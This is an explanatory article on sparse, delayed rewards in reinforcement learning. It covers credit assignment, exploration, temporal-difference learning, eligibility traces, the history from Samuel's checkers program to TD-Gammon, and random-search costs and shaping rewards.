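# Sparse extrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning: delayed reward, exploration and credit assignment

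## What a sparse reward is, and the three obstacles it creates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Nobody shows the agent the right action. When it acts, its surroundings (the environment) change and it receives a number, the reward, which is higher when things go well. A chess program in training might receive 1 for winning a game and 0 for everything else, including each of the forty or so moves it makes before the game ends.

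A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere and often comes only at the end of a task. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) calls the opposite a dense reward, which arrives after almost every action. Sparse rewards make learning hard for three reasons that are easy to confuse: the reward comes late, the agent may never reach it by chance, and when it does come, it doesn't show which actions earned it. Researchers have worked on these obstacles since the first game-playing programs of the 1950s, and *SpikeCredit* (2026) still describes sparse rewards as a fundamental challenge, particularly in tasks with many steps.

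### The basic terms and formulas

The *state* is the situation at a given step, such as the position on a chessboard, and an *action* is what the agent does there. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which usually gives a probability for each action $a$ in each state $s$. An *episode* is one complete run of a task, ending in, for example, a win, a loss or a submitted answer.

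The *extrinsic reward* is the reward that comes from the task itself and defines success. Designers often add other rewards during training, called *auxiliary rewards*. If the chess program also gets 0.05 for each piece it captures, the 0.05 is auxiliary, because a program that captures many pieces but loses the game has still failed.

What the agent should maximise is a total over the episode, since a move that pays nothing now may win the game later. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), define the *return* from step $t$ as the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, with later rewards discounted:

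$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by one per cent. With $\gamma = 1$, a reward counts the same whenever it comes.

The *value function* gives the expected return from a state:

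$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

The value of state $s$ is the average return over very many runs that start from $s$ and follow the policy $\pi$. When the only reward is 1 for success at the end and there is no discount, this average is the probability of success. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) builds on that equality. If a chess position has value 0.7, the current policy wins seven games in ten from there, and a move to a position with value 0.8 adds 0.1 to its chance of winning. An action's *advantage* is the value of taking that action minus the value of the state beforehand. If each action fully determines the next state, the advantage of a step is exactly the change in the probability of success.

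The agent does not know the true values and has to estimate them from episodes. *Temporal-difference learning* does this without waiting for the end. At each step it computes an error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is the reward just received, plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the earlier estimate for the current one. A positive error means that the earlier estimate was too low by the standard of the later one, so the method raises it by some fraction of the error. Suppose the program rated a position at 0.6, the opponent blundered, and the next position rates 0.8. Without discounting the error is 0.2, and the rating of the first position goes up although the game is still running.

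The other basic method, the *policy gradient*, changes the policy directly. For an episode with a single final reward $R$, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; R \,\right]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, typically the weights of a neural network, and $J$ is the expected return. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to nudge those numbers so that action $a_t$ becomes more likely in state $s_t$. The method multiplies that nudge by the reward and adds up over the episode. (Where rewards also come along the way, the return after each action takes the place of $R$.)

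Because the same $R$ multiplies every term in the sum, a win makes every action in the episode more likely, including the blunders. A loss with $R = 0$ changes nothing. Most programs subtract a *baseline* from $R$, such as the average reward over recent episodes, so that losses make the actions taken less likely while wins still make them more likely. This usually makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction.

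### Three small tasks

Real tasks mix the three obstacles. Each of the tasks below has one of them and as little as possible of the others.

A late reward can be hard to learn from even when it is easy to find and its cause is clear. Suppose an agent chooses left or right, then goes through 500 steps with only one available action at each. At the end it receives a reward of 1 if it chose left and 0 if it chose right. An agent that chooses at random gets the reward in half its episodes on average, and only the first choice can affect the outcome. But with a discount of 0.99, the reward is worth only $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$ at the moment of choosing. If going right gave an immediate reward of 0.01, an agent that maximised its discounted return would choose that over the later reward of 1. Errors in the value estimates also matter more when the two options differ in value by less than 0.01.

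Setting the discount to 1 stops the reward from shrinking, but temporal-difference learning is still slow. In its simplest form, with all estimates starting at zero, the first winning episode corrects only the estimate for the last state before the reward. Each later winning episode extends the correction back by one state, so it reaches the original choice in the 501st. Waiting for the full return avoids this delay, but in a task with more randomness, chance can affect the return a great deal over 500 steps. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that the variance of the observed outcome grows with the time between the action and the outcome.

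**Random play may hardly ever reach the reward.** Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after 20 correct presses in a row, and a wrong press ends the episode with no reward. Random play opens it about once in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ attempts. The delay is short, and credit assignment is easy because all 20 presses were necessary. But until the lock first opens, $R$ is zero in every episode, so every term of the policy gradient is zero and the agent keeps pressing buttons at random. After 100,000 attempts, the chance that it has opened the lock even once is about 9%.

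*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point with a large grid where only the goal square gives a reward. Under random movement, the return is likely to be zero for every state and action the agent visits, so the agent has no basis for preferring one action over another. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) reports a practical example in which a language model was trained to sort words into categories. A strict reward, 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, stayed essentially at zero for 100,000 episodes, leaving the model almost no signal to learn from. A graded reward for closeness in meaning rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two rewards are on different scales, so this rise does not show how many exact matches the model learned to produce.

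In one hypothetical task, an agent makes 100 free binary choices per episode, and only the 37th affects the result. On that choice, button A wins and button B loses. Rewards are undiscounted. Random play wins half the time, so the agent has plenty of successes to learn from, but the reward doesn't indicate which choice produced them.

Suppose the agent uses a policy gradient with a baseline of one half and a separate adjustable number for each choice. After every episode, the method pushes all 100 choices by the same amount, towards the button just pressed if the episode was a win and away from it if it was a loss. The push on the 37th choice always favours A, while the push on each of the others is equally likely to favour either button. So 99 of the 100 pushes in any one episode are noise, and only repeated episodes can distinguish the useful one. If the agent plays 100 episodes before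 changing its policy, the 37th choice gets 100 pushes towards A, while a typical irrelevant choice gets a net push of about 10 towards one button or the other.

Averaging needs only a hundred episodes in the toy task, which is easy because the choices do not affect each other and the deciding one always comes at the same step. In chess, positions seldom recur after the opening, and whether a move was good depends on the moves that followed it. Averaging therefore needs far more games, or some way to treat similar positions alike.

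Pignatelli and colleagues use an even smaller example to distinguish credit assignment from good play. The first action of the episode determines the result and later actions have no effect, so any policy that gets the first action right is optimal. An agent can therefore play perfectly with wrong estimates of which actions mattered, and the errors only show when the task changes.

The three tasks also differ in their true value functions under random play, without discounting. In the delay task, the value starts at 0.5 and jumps to 1 or 0 when the agent chooses, 500 steps before the reward. In the hidden-cause task, it stays at 0.5 for 36 steps, jumps at the 37th and then stays constant. In the lock, it starts at about one in a million and doubles with every correct press, so the right and wrong buttons differ in value from the first press. An agent that knew these values would face none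 of the three obstacles, but it has to learn them from its own episodes, and each task interferes with that learning in a different way.

### How much a win or a loss can tell

A win-or-loss result is a single yes or no, and there is an exact limit on how much a yes or no can teach. If the agent wins with probability $p$, the average information in the result, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

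One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Each of the formula's two terms multiplies the probability of a result by how surprising that result would be. An agent that nearly always loses learns almost nothing from another loss. It would learn a lot from a win, but it rarely wins. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) derives the maximum, which is exactly 1 bit at a success rate of one half.

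| Chance of winning | Average information per episode |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 1 in 4 | 0.81 bits |
| 1 in 8 | 0.54 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 1,048,576 (the lock) | 0.00002 bits |

The lock's combination contains 20 bits of information. At 0.00002 bits per attempt, an agent needs roughly a million attempts to learn it, which matches the number of possible combinations. Because the formula is symmetric, an agent that wins 99% of the time learns as little per episode as one that wins 1% of the time. *bits per sample* uses this to explain why training against a near-equal opponent has worked so well, because such an opponent keeps the agent's chance of winning near one half. The argument measures only the signal available in the reward, and Zhu and colleagues do not conclude that training should always keep the success rate at 50%.

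A sparse reward gives an agent much less information than supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct answer. Suppose the agent must guess one word out of 100,000 and starts with no idea which is right. Being told the word gives it about 17 bits of information, while being told only whether its guess was right gives it about 0.0002 bits on average. According to *bits per sample*, learning is also uneven when success is this rare, because most batches of attempts contain no success, and when one does, the policy shifts sharply towards it.

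A high rate of information helps an agent with exploration but doesn't solve credit assignment, because the number of bits per episode only limits how much the agent can learn from a result, and it may learn much less. In the hidden-cause task, every result supplies a full bit. There are 200 possibilities to tell apart, since any of the 100 choices could be the one that matters and either of its two buttons could be the winning one. Eight bits can distinguish 256 possibilities, so an ideal learner that knew how the task was built could expect to find the right one in about eight episodes. The policy gradient doesn't use that knowledge. It applies each result to all 100 choices, so many of its updates are needed to separate the choice that mattered from the rest.

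Some bits are also more useful than others. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, argues that a final reward gives few bits but that all of them concern the actual goal, whereas most of what a language model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task. An experiment by Morris and colleagues fits this argument. They trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on grade-school arithmetic problems with only 13 trainable parameters. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91% when they rewarded correct final answers, but only to 83% when they trained the same 13 parameters on worked solutions. Their explanation is that useful information correlates with the reward and builds up over repeated attempts while the rest cancels out, whereas nothing in a worked solution marks which parts matter. They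 also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in earlier training, so adjusting the 13 parameters probably drew out a skill the model largely had already.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts about 5.3 million episodes in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason from rewards on its answers. At one bit per episode, those rewards supplied well under a megabyte of information to a model already trained on a large part of the internet. A small amount of relevant information can redirect an agent that sometimes succeeds, but it helps much less when the agent starts from nothing, and an agent facing the lock receives hardly any.

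### Sparse and delayed are different properties

A reward can be delayed without being sparse. Suppose an agent runs the boiler of a large building and receives a reward every minute for how close the rooms are to 20 degrees. The rewards are frequent, but each depends mostly on what the boiler did an hour earlier. A reward can also be sparse without being delayed, as when only one of ten thousand buttons gives a reward, but gives it as soon as the agent presses it. A win at the end of a long game is usually both, which is probably why people so often use the two words interchangeably. Pignatelli and colleagues criticize this confusion and distinguish tasks with delayed effects, where actions may cause outcomes frequently but late, from sparse tasks, where the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, except in a few rare instances.

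How to classify delay is less settled. Pignatelli and colleagues place it inside credit assignment, as the "depth" in a classification by depth, density and breadth. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) also treats delay and credit assignment as one difficulty. In that work, a model prunes the map that a robot uses to explore, and success is measured by how much of the area the robot has covered by the end of the episode. Because the reward reflects the whole episode, it was hard to tell which pruning decisions had helped. Small intermediate rewards for immediate gains in knowledge reduced the problem but did not remove it, and the model could not have learned a value function without them.

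It makes sense to group them together, because a late reward nearly always follows many other choices that can be mistaken for its cause. Many learning methods make this worse by giving more credit to recent actions. The agent then becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before the reward, even if the real cause was hundreds of steps earlier.

These obstacles are worth separating because they have different remedies. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 1 restores the full reward in the delay task, but it does not help the agent distinguish the 37th choice from its neighbours. On the lock, no method of assigning credit helps until an attempt succeeds, and an agent whose search opens the lock once may still be unable to repeat it.

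### Why designers still choose sparse rewards

Designers have two main reasons not to simply reward the agent more often, and both appear in *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (2016). A more informative reward can be hard to write by hand, and it can bias the solutions the agent finds.

*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) gives navigation as an example of a task where a reward for each step is difficult to design. A small reward for every metre closer to the goal would also reward the agent for walking into a dead end that points the right way. Rewarding progress along the shortest route would work, but the designer would have to know that route. It is easier to check whether the agent has arrived, which takes one line of code. The same is true of checking whether a chess game is won or a sum is correct.

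The second reason is that the designer may not know the best way to reach the goal. *Book Review*, a summary of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, lists as an advantage of the approach that the designer need specify only the ultimate goal, winning at chess, and no subgoals such as capturing pieces. Rewarding captures builds in a theory of how to play chess, one that is decent for a beginner but steers a program away from the sacrifices that win games. Rewarding only wins assumes nothing about method, so the program is free to find moves that its designer would not have thought to reward.

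## Learning board games from wins and losses, 1955 to 1995

In 1955 Allen Newell was designing a chess program that would learn from its own games. He thought it "extremely doubtful whether there is enough information in 'win, lose or draw'" to permit any learning in the time available, and concluded that each game had to yield far more information than its result. Minsky quoted the passage and agreed with it in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). By 1995 a backgammon program whose only reward was the result of each game was playing almost as well as the best human players in the world. It succeeded partly because its learning rule supplies a signal at every move, and much of the rest of its success came from properties of backgammon that made learning easier.

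### Minsky's statement of the problem

In an early survey of artificial intelligence, Minsky described what he called the credit-assignment problem. A game of chess or checkers has a clear result, but that result depends on a vast number of decisions. Minsky asked whether each of a million decisions could receive a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works where the parts receiving the credit are nearly independent, but that machines built from such parts are weak problem-solvers. When decisions depend on one another, he expected the running times to become "fantastic".

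Minsky's example of failure was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It filled 64 memory locations with random instructions, ran them, and checked whether they had done a simple job such as combining two bits with a logical AND. After a success, it made each of the 64 instructions more likely to reappear in the same location. The program learned to solve a few very simple problems, but took about a thousand times as long as blind guessing would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because single instructions do little alone and only a working group of them can deserve credit.

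He also described the "mesa phenomenon", in which a small change to a program working on a hard problem usually makes no difference to performance but occasionally makes a very large one. A learner that changes one instruction at a time therefore usually learns nothing from a change. This is the exploration obstacle, and it also applied to Friedberg's program.

Newell's remedy was to break the game into subgoals. Reaching a subgoal reinforces whatever rule suggested it, so a single game supplies many small results. Minsky added a device that learns which signals have usually come before a reward, and then issues a reward itself when they appear. Psychologists call this secondary reinforcement. If a player usually wins after gaining a rook, gaining a rook becomes rewarding, then so does whatever usually leads to gaining a rook, and the chain grows backwards from the win. Minsky warned that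 because the device also learns from rewards it issues itself, its values may drift until they no longer serve the original goal.

He also thought that a system would need a graded series of easier problems before it could solve very hard ones, with each problem within reach of the methods learned on earlier ones. The only alternatives he saw were building in advanced abilities from the start or searching on the scale of biological evolution. He briefly suggested giving machines that predict the results of their actions extra reward for novel predictions that came true, which might produce "a sort of curiosity". Researchers took up this idea seriously decades later.

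### A signal at every move: Samuel's checkers program

Minsky already knew of one program that learned before a game ended. Arthur Samuel's checkers program scored a position by adding up features such as mobility and control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and worked backwards on the assumption that it would always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest.

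The current position therefore had two scores, one from looking at it directly and one from looking ahead. Samuel called the difference Delta and used its sign to adjust the weights. If the direct score was 3 and the look-ahead score was 5, Delta was positive, and the program shifted its weights so that it would score such positions higher next time. Minsky remarked that it was impractical to play out a whole game for each step of learning. Samuel's program did not have to, because it could learn something from every move.

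In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 to 10 hours of machine time. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he described a much stronger version that still could not outplay checkers masters.

A weakness of delta is that it doesn't depend on winning. A program that gave every position the same score would have no error to learn from. The scores have to be tied to the game in some other way, and Samuel used the count of pieces. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the program's goal as better play measured by piece advantage, which is highly correlated with winning. Samuel had therefore worked around Newell's doubt without really testing it, because his program had a dense substitute for the win.

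### Temporal-difference learning step by step

Richard Sutton, Barto's first doctoral student, developed the idea into temporal-difference learning in his 1984 dissertation. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) presented it as a way to predict any later event, such as Saturday's weather, not only the result of a game.

A chain of five states shows the mechanics. The agent starts in state 1 and passes through states 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the end, where it receives the only reward, which is 1. It has no choices to make and there is no discount, so the true value of every state is 1. All estimates start at 0. After each step, the method takes the error $\delta_t$ defined earlier and corrects the state just left by a fraction $\alpha$ of it:

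$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Let $\alpha$ be 0.5. In the first episode, the steps between states produce no error because every estimate is still 0. The last step gives a reward of 1 where the estimate was 0, so the error is 1, and half of it raises the estimate for state 5 to 0.5. In the second episode, the step from state 4 to state 5 produces an error of 0.5, which raises the estimate for state 4 to 0.25. The reward then raises the estimate for state 5 to 0.75.

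| Episodes completed | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

State 1 does not change at all until the fifth episode, and it needs nine episodes to reach 0.5.

*Eligibility traces* speed this up. Each state carries a number, its trace $e(s)$, which records how recently the agent was there. At every step all the traces shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and the trace of the current state goes up by 1. The method then applies each error to all states at once, in proportion to their traces:

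$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\,e(s)$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, the traces at the end of the first episode are 1 for state 5, then 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41 going back to state 1. The single error of 1 therefore raises the value of state 5 to 0.5, as before, but also raises the value of state 1 to 0.20, which the simpler method takes seven episodes to reach.

With $\lambda = 0$ only the current state has a trace, which gives the simple method again. At the other extreme, $\lambda = 1$, nothing fades (when there is no discount), and every later error reaches every earlier state in full. If the program holds its estimates fixed until the episode ends, those errors add up neatly. For an episode with final result $z$,

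$$\big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) + \big(V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_{t+1})\big) + \dots + \big(z - V(s_T)\big) = z - V(s_t)$$

Every estimate except the first cancels, so the total correction is the same as if the method had waited for the result and compared each state's estimate with it. Sutton's family of methods, TD($\lambda$), therefore ranges continuously from learning only from the next estimate to learning only from the final result.

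Traces speed up learning from delayed rewards, but they have little effect over a long delay unless $\lambda$ is very close to 1. Over the 500 steps of the earlier delay task, a trace with $\lambda = 0.9$ shrinks to about $10^{-23}$. Sutton mentions an alternative, which is to store the finished episode and update its states from last to first. Each state then learns from a next state whose value already reflects the reward, so one pass carries that information back to the start. However, the agent has to remember the whole episode and can't learn until it ends. Methods from 2018 onwards move the reward itself back to the actions that led to it.

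State values are enough to choose moves in a board game, because a program that knows the rules can look at the position each move would produce and pick the best. An agent that cannot foresee the results of its actions needs a value for each action. Chris Watkins's *Q-learning*, from his 1989 thesis, learns these directly:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\left[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a) - Q(s_t, a_t)\,\right]$$

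$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards. The formula uses the value of the best action in the next state, whatever the agent actually does there, so the agent can try poor moves without lowering the estimated values of the positions that came before them. The basic rule still moves value back only one step at a time.

Updating one estimate from the next is also the core of dynamic programming, a planning method that the mathematician Richard Bellman named in 1953. Barto was surprised by the connection, and found no publication in which Samuel or Bellman referred to the other.

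### Why learn from a guess when the true result is coming?

Correcting an estimate with a later estimate can work better than waiting for the actual result, even when that result will soon be available. Sutton gives an example. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain backgammon position wins only 10% of the time. One day a position the player has never seen leads to this bad position, and the player wins anyway. A method that learns from final results counts the new position as a winner. Temporal-difference learning moves its estimate towards 10%, which is much nearer the truth, since the rest of the game was luck.

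The weakness of full returns is their high *variance*. From a position with a 10% chance of winning, a single result is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. It takes 100 games to bring the typical error of the average down to 0.03. The stored estimate of 10% already incorporates the results of those games.

Temporal-difference estimates have *bias* instead. If the bad position really wins 30% of the time, the new position's estimate will be wrong too, until further games correct the old one. Sutton also describes a case where the method can go wrong even when the old estimate is an accurate average. The bad position might nearly always lead to a loss, but always lead to a win when the player reaches it from the new position. A learner that treats both arrivals as the same state gives the new position too low a value, while one that waits for the result gets it right. This happens in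 practice whenever the agent's description of a state leaves out something that matters later.

To see which effect was larger, Sutton tested the methods on a random walk over five states in a row. Each walk started in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until it left the row, with a result of 1 on the right and 0 on the left. The true values of the states, from left to right, are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton built 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the methods went through each set repeatedly until their estimates settled, $\lambda = 0$ gave the smallest error. When they saw each set only once, the best value was about 0.3, because $\lambda = 0$ was slow to carry results back to earlier states. The error was largest in both cases with $\lambda = 1$, which learns from the final result alone.

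That outcome reflects the good deal of luck in ten walks. Setting $\lambda = 1$ finds the estimates closest to the results in the training set, but fitting the luck in those results does not help predict the next walk. Sutton proved that $\lambda = 0$, under repeated presentation, converges to the values implied by the best-fitting model of how states follow one another. He also gave the first proof that a temporal-difference method converges to the correct predictions on average. Both proofs assume that the estimates are linear in the features of the state and that those features distinguish every state from the others, and neither proof covers a neural network that chooses its own moves.

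### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro tried that with backgammon, a race in which two players roll dice to move their checkers around a track in opposite directions. A player can send a lone enemy checker back by landing on it. The game has about $10^{20}$ positions. Conventional dynamic programming sweeps through all of them repeatedly, and Barto estimates that a single sweep would have taken the fastest computers of the day over a thousand years. Looking far ahead was also impractical, because each turn has 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves each, or several hundred continuations.

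The program had to judge positions well instead. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that takes in a position and puts out four numbers, its estimates for an ordinary win and a double-value win (a "gammon") by either side. After every move the program changed the network's weights $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{\,t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

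where $Y_t$ is the network's output for the position at step $t$. (With four outputs, the four changes add up.) The sum is an eligibility trace for weights in place of states: it records how much each weight has recently influenced the estimates. At the end of the game the actual result took the place of $Y_{t+1}$. That was the only reward.

The network played both sides, always choosing the move with the best estimated outcome for the side to move. It started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit opposing checkers and to avoid leaving its own exposed. It learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands of games. The best network given only the raw board position had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games. It then played about as well as Neurogammon,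 Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from records of expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

Tesauro then gave the network the same hand-made features that Neurogammon had used, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit. The resulting program, TD-Gammon 1.0, far surpassed Neurogammon. The features were extra inputs and carried no reward, so the network still had to learn how much a strong blockade helped it win. A reward for building blockades would have fixed that value in advance.

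Later versions had more training (more than a million games in total, by Barto's estimate) and a short look-ahead search, so the features alone cannot explain their results.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result | Per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | Robertie, Magriel and Davis | 51 | 13 points lost | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | Leading players at the 1992 World Cup | 38 | 7 points lost | −0.18 |
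| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | 1 point lost | −0.03 |

Bill Robertie, a former world champion, went ahead of TD-Gammon 2.1 only in the last game of their 40-game session, but luck plays a large part in so few games. Experts later adopted one of the program's opening moves, which is better evidence of its strength. For thirty years, nearly all of them had played the same bold move when they opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. TD-Gammon chose a different one. Its own simulations supported this choice, but they could have been repeating its errors. A few leading players then tried the move and did well in tournaments, and the old opening virtually disappeared.

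The network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the differences that decide expert moves. Tesauro explains that the network could still play well because the positions a player chooses between are very similar, so its errors are about the same for all of them and it still ranks them correctly.

### How much was the method, and how much was backgammon?

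Tesauro gave much of the credit for the program's success to the dice. They vary the games of a program that plays itself, which might otherwise repeat a narrow set of games and settle on a bad strategy that happens to work against itself, as earlier experimenters had seen in checkers and Go. Dice also make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to a similar one, whereas a chess position is in principle won, lost or drawn, and a small change can alter the result. The network could also begin by learning simple rules such as "exposed checkers are bad", which need only a weighted sum of what is on the board. In backgammon, such a sum already plays better than a typical human beginner.

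Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, removed temporal-difference learning to test how much the game itself contributed to successful learning. They started with a network of 3,980 weights, all set to zero. They played a slightly altered copy against the original and moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's if the copy won at least three games out of four. To reduce the effect of luck, they played the games in pairs with the same dice and the order of play reversed. As the network improved, they raised the threshold to five wins out of six and then seven out of eight. The method did not assign credit or blame to individual moves. After 100,000 rounds the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences, and their best network reached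 about 45%.

They also replaced self-play with a fixed opponent. Against a weak opponent, the network learned quickly, then slowed down as it began to win most games. Against a strong one, it learned slowly until it could win sometimes, then sped up. Self-play worked better than either because the opponent improved along with the learner. This kept the learner's chance of winning near one half, where the result of a game is most informative. In this sense, self-play supplied the graded series of problems that Minsky had asked for, without anyone having to design it.

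Backgammon itself helped keep results informative. Pollack and Blair played out positions from their network's games many times and found that, while the two sides could still hit each other's pieces, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%. An early blunder rarely decided the game, so the network could still learn from later moves. Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning gave TD-Gammon some advantage but was not essential to its success.

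In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro (1998) objected that the two programs were not close in strength. He ran his 1992 networks against Pubeval, and the one that matched Pollack and Blair's in size won nearly 56% of its games. He estimated that the gap between that and 40 to 45% is worth 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, he reached 41%, and the weights stayed so small that the network acted as a simple weighted sum. His working hypothesis was that trial and error on whole games had found the beginner's rules but missed everything that depends on context, such as how a point on the board can be valuable early in the game and a liability later.

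Both sides seem to be right about different things. Pollack and Blair's network is the better test of Newell's doubt because it learned only from wins and losses. Its fewer than 800,000 training games supplied at most 100 kilobytes of information, which was enough for respectable play. But it apparently stopped improving at the level where features count separately. TD-Gammon got more information from each game, as Newell had said a learner must, and it did so without subgoals. Its learning rule used the order of positions in a game to carry results back to earlier positions.

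Neither experiment tested exploration much, because reaching a reward in backgammon is easy. Pieces move only forwards unless an opponent hits them, so even two random players finish within several thousand moves, and one of them always wins. Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder, because a program that judged positions by a weighted sum of what is on the board might play worse than a beginner. He also thought that games without dice would need some artificial source of variety. (Go programs did eventually learn from self-play, with much larger networks and far more search.) In some games without dice, two random players can move their pieces back and forth for ever. Tesauro wrote that a network starting from random play in such a game could not learn at all, because it would never receive the final reward.

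## Why undirected search fails, and which shaping rewards are safe, 1991 to 2003

Tesauro's warning about games that random players might never finish applies to any task with a single distant goal. Whitehead (1991) worked out how long a Q-learning agent takes to reach such a goal for the first time. The agent starts with all its value estimates at zero and receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other step. Until it first reaches the goal, its estimates stay at zero, so it has no reason to prefer any action and chooses actions at random. If random steps lead away from the goal more often than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the task.

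Over the next twelve years researchers developed two remedies: changing the agent's starting estimates and adding rewards for progress. Progress rewards sometimes taught agents to go round in circles, but in 1999 researchers proved that one kind cannot cause this. In 2003 Eric Wiewiora proved that, for Q-learning, these safe progress rewards have exactly the same effect as changing the starting estimates.

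### How long a random search takes

Whitehead assumed that every state offers the same mix of actions, except for the states farthest from the goal, where a step away has no effect. Only the distance to the goal then matters. Suppose each step leads away from the goal with probability $p$ and towards it otherwise, and let $h_j$ be the average number of steps the agent needs to get from distance $j$ to distance $j-1$. It always uses one step. If that step leads away, the agent has to recover the lost ground and then try again:

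$$h_j = 1 + p\,(h_{j+1} + h_j) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h_j = \frac{1}{1-p} + \frac{p}{1-p}\,h_{j+1}$$

When $p$ is above one half, each extra layer of states behind the agent therefore multiplies the search time by about $p/(1-p)$. The table applies the formula to a goal 10 steps away in a space whose farthest states are 100 steps from the goal.

| Chance that a random step leads away | Average steps to reach the goal |
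| --- | --- |
| 45% | 100 |
| 49% | 490 |
| 50% | 1,910 |
| 51% | 22,500 |
| 55% | 25 billion |

Whitehead expected that in many interesting tasks, a random action would make progress less than half the time. For example, a robot that fits engine parts together at random will do something useless or harmful far more often than it will add the right part next.

A random walk can need exponentially many steps to reach a goal even when each mistake moves it back only one state. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, compared two rows of $n$ states with the goal at the end. In the "reset" space, each state after the first has one action that leads forward and one that leads back to the start. A random walk needs $3 \cdot 2^{n-2} - 2$ steps on average, or about 1.6 million for 21 states. In the "quicksand" space, a mistake leads back only one state, but two of the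 three actions are mistakes, and the average is $2^{n+1} - 3n - 1$ steps, or about 4.2 million for 21 states.

Taking actions in strict rotation, as Claude Shannon's maze-searching electronic mouse did in the late 1940s, can be just as slow. Koenig showed that with unlucky tie-breaking, this method takes exactly as many steps in both spaces as a random walk takes on average.

Random exploration still works in many practical tasks, and *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) offers an explanation. In many environments, an agent can act well by estimating how much reward random play collects after each action, then looking ahead a few steps at most. The amount of training needed grows exponentially only with the length of this look-ahead, called the "effective horizon", which is typically much shorter than the episode. This doesn't help with the 20-press lock described earlier, because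 random play there almost never produces a reward to base estimates on.

### Step costs and optimistic starting values

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that Q-learning could avoid an exponentially long search without changing its learning rule. The designer can either give the agent a reward of −1 for every step, or keep the goal reward and start all the value estimates high.

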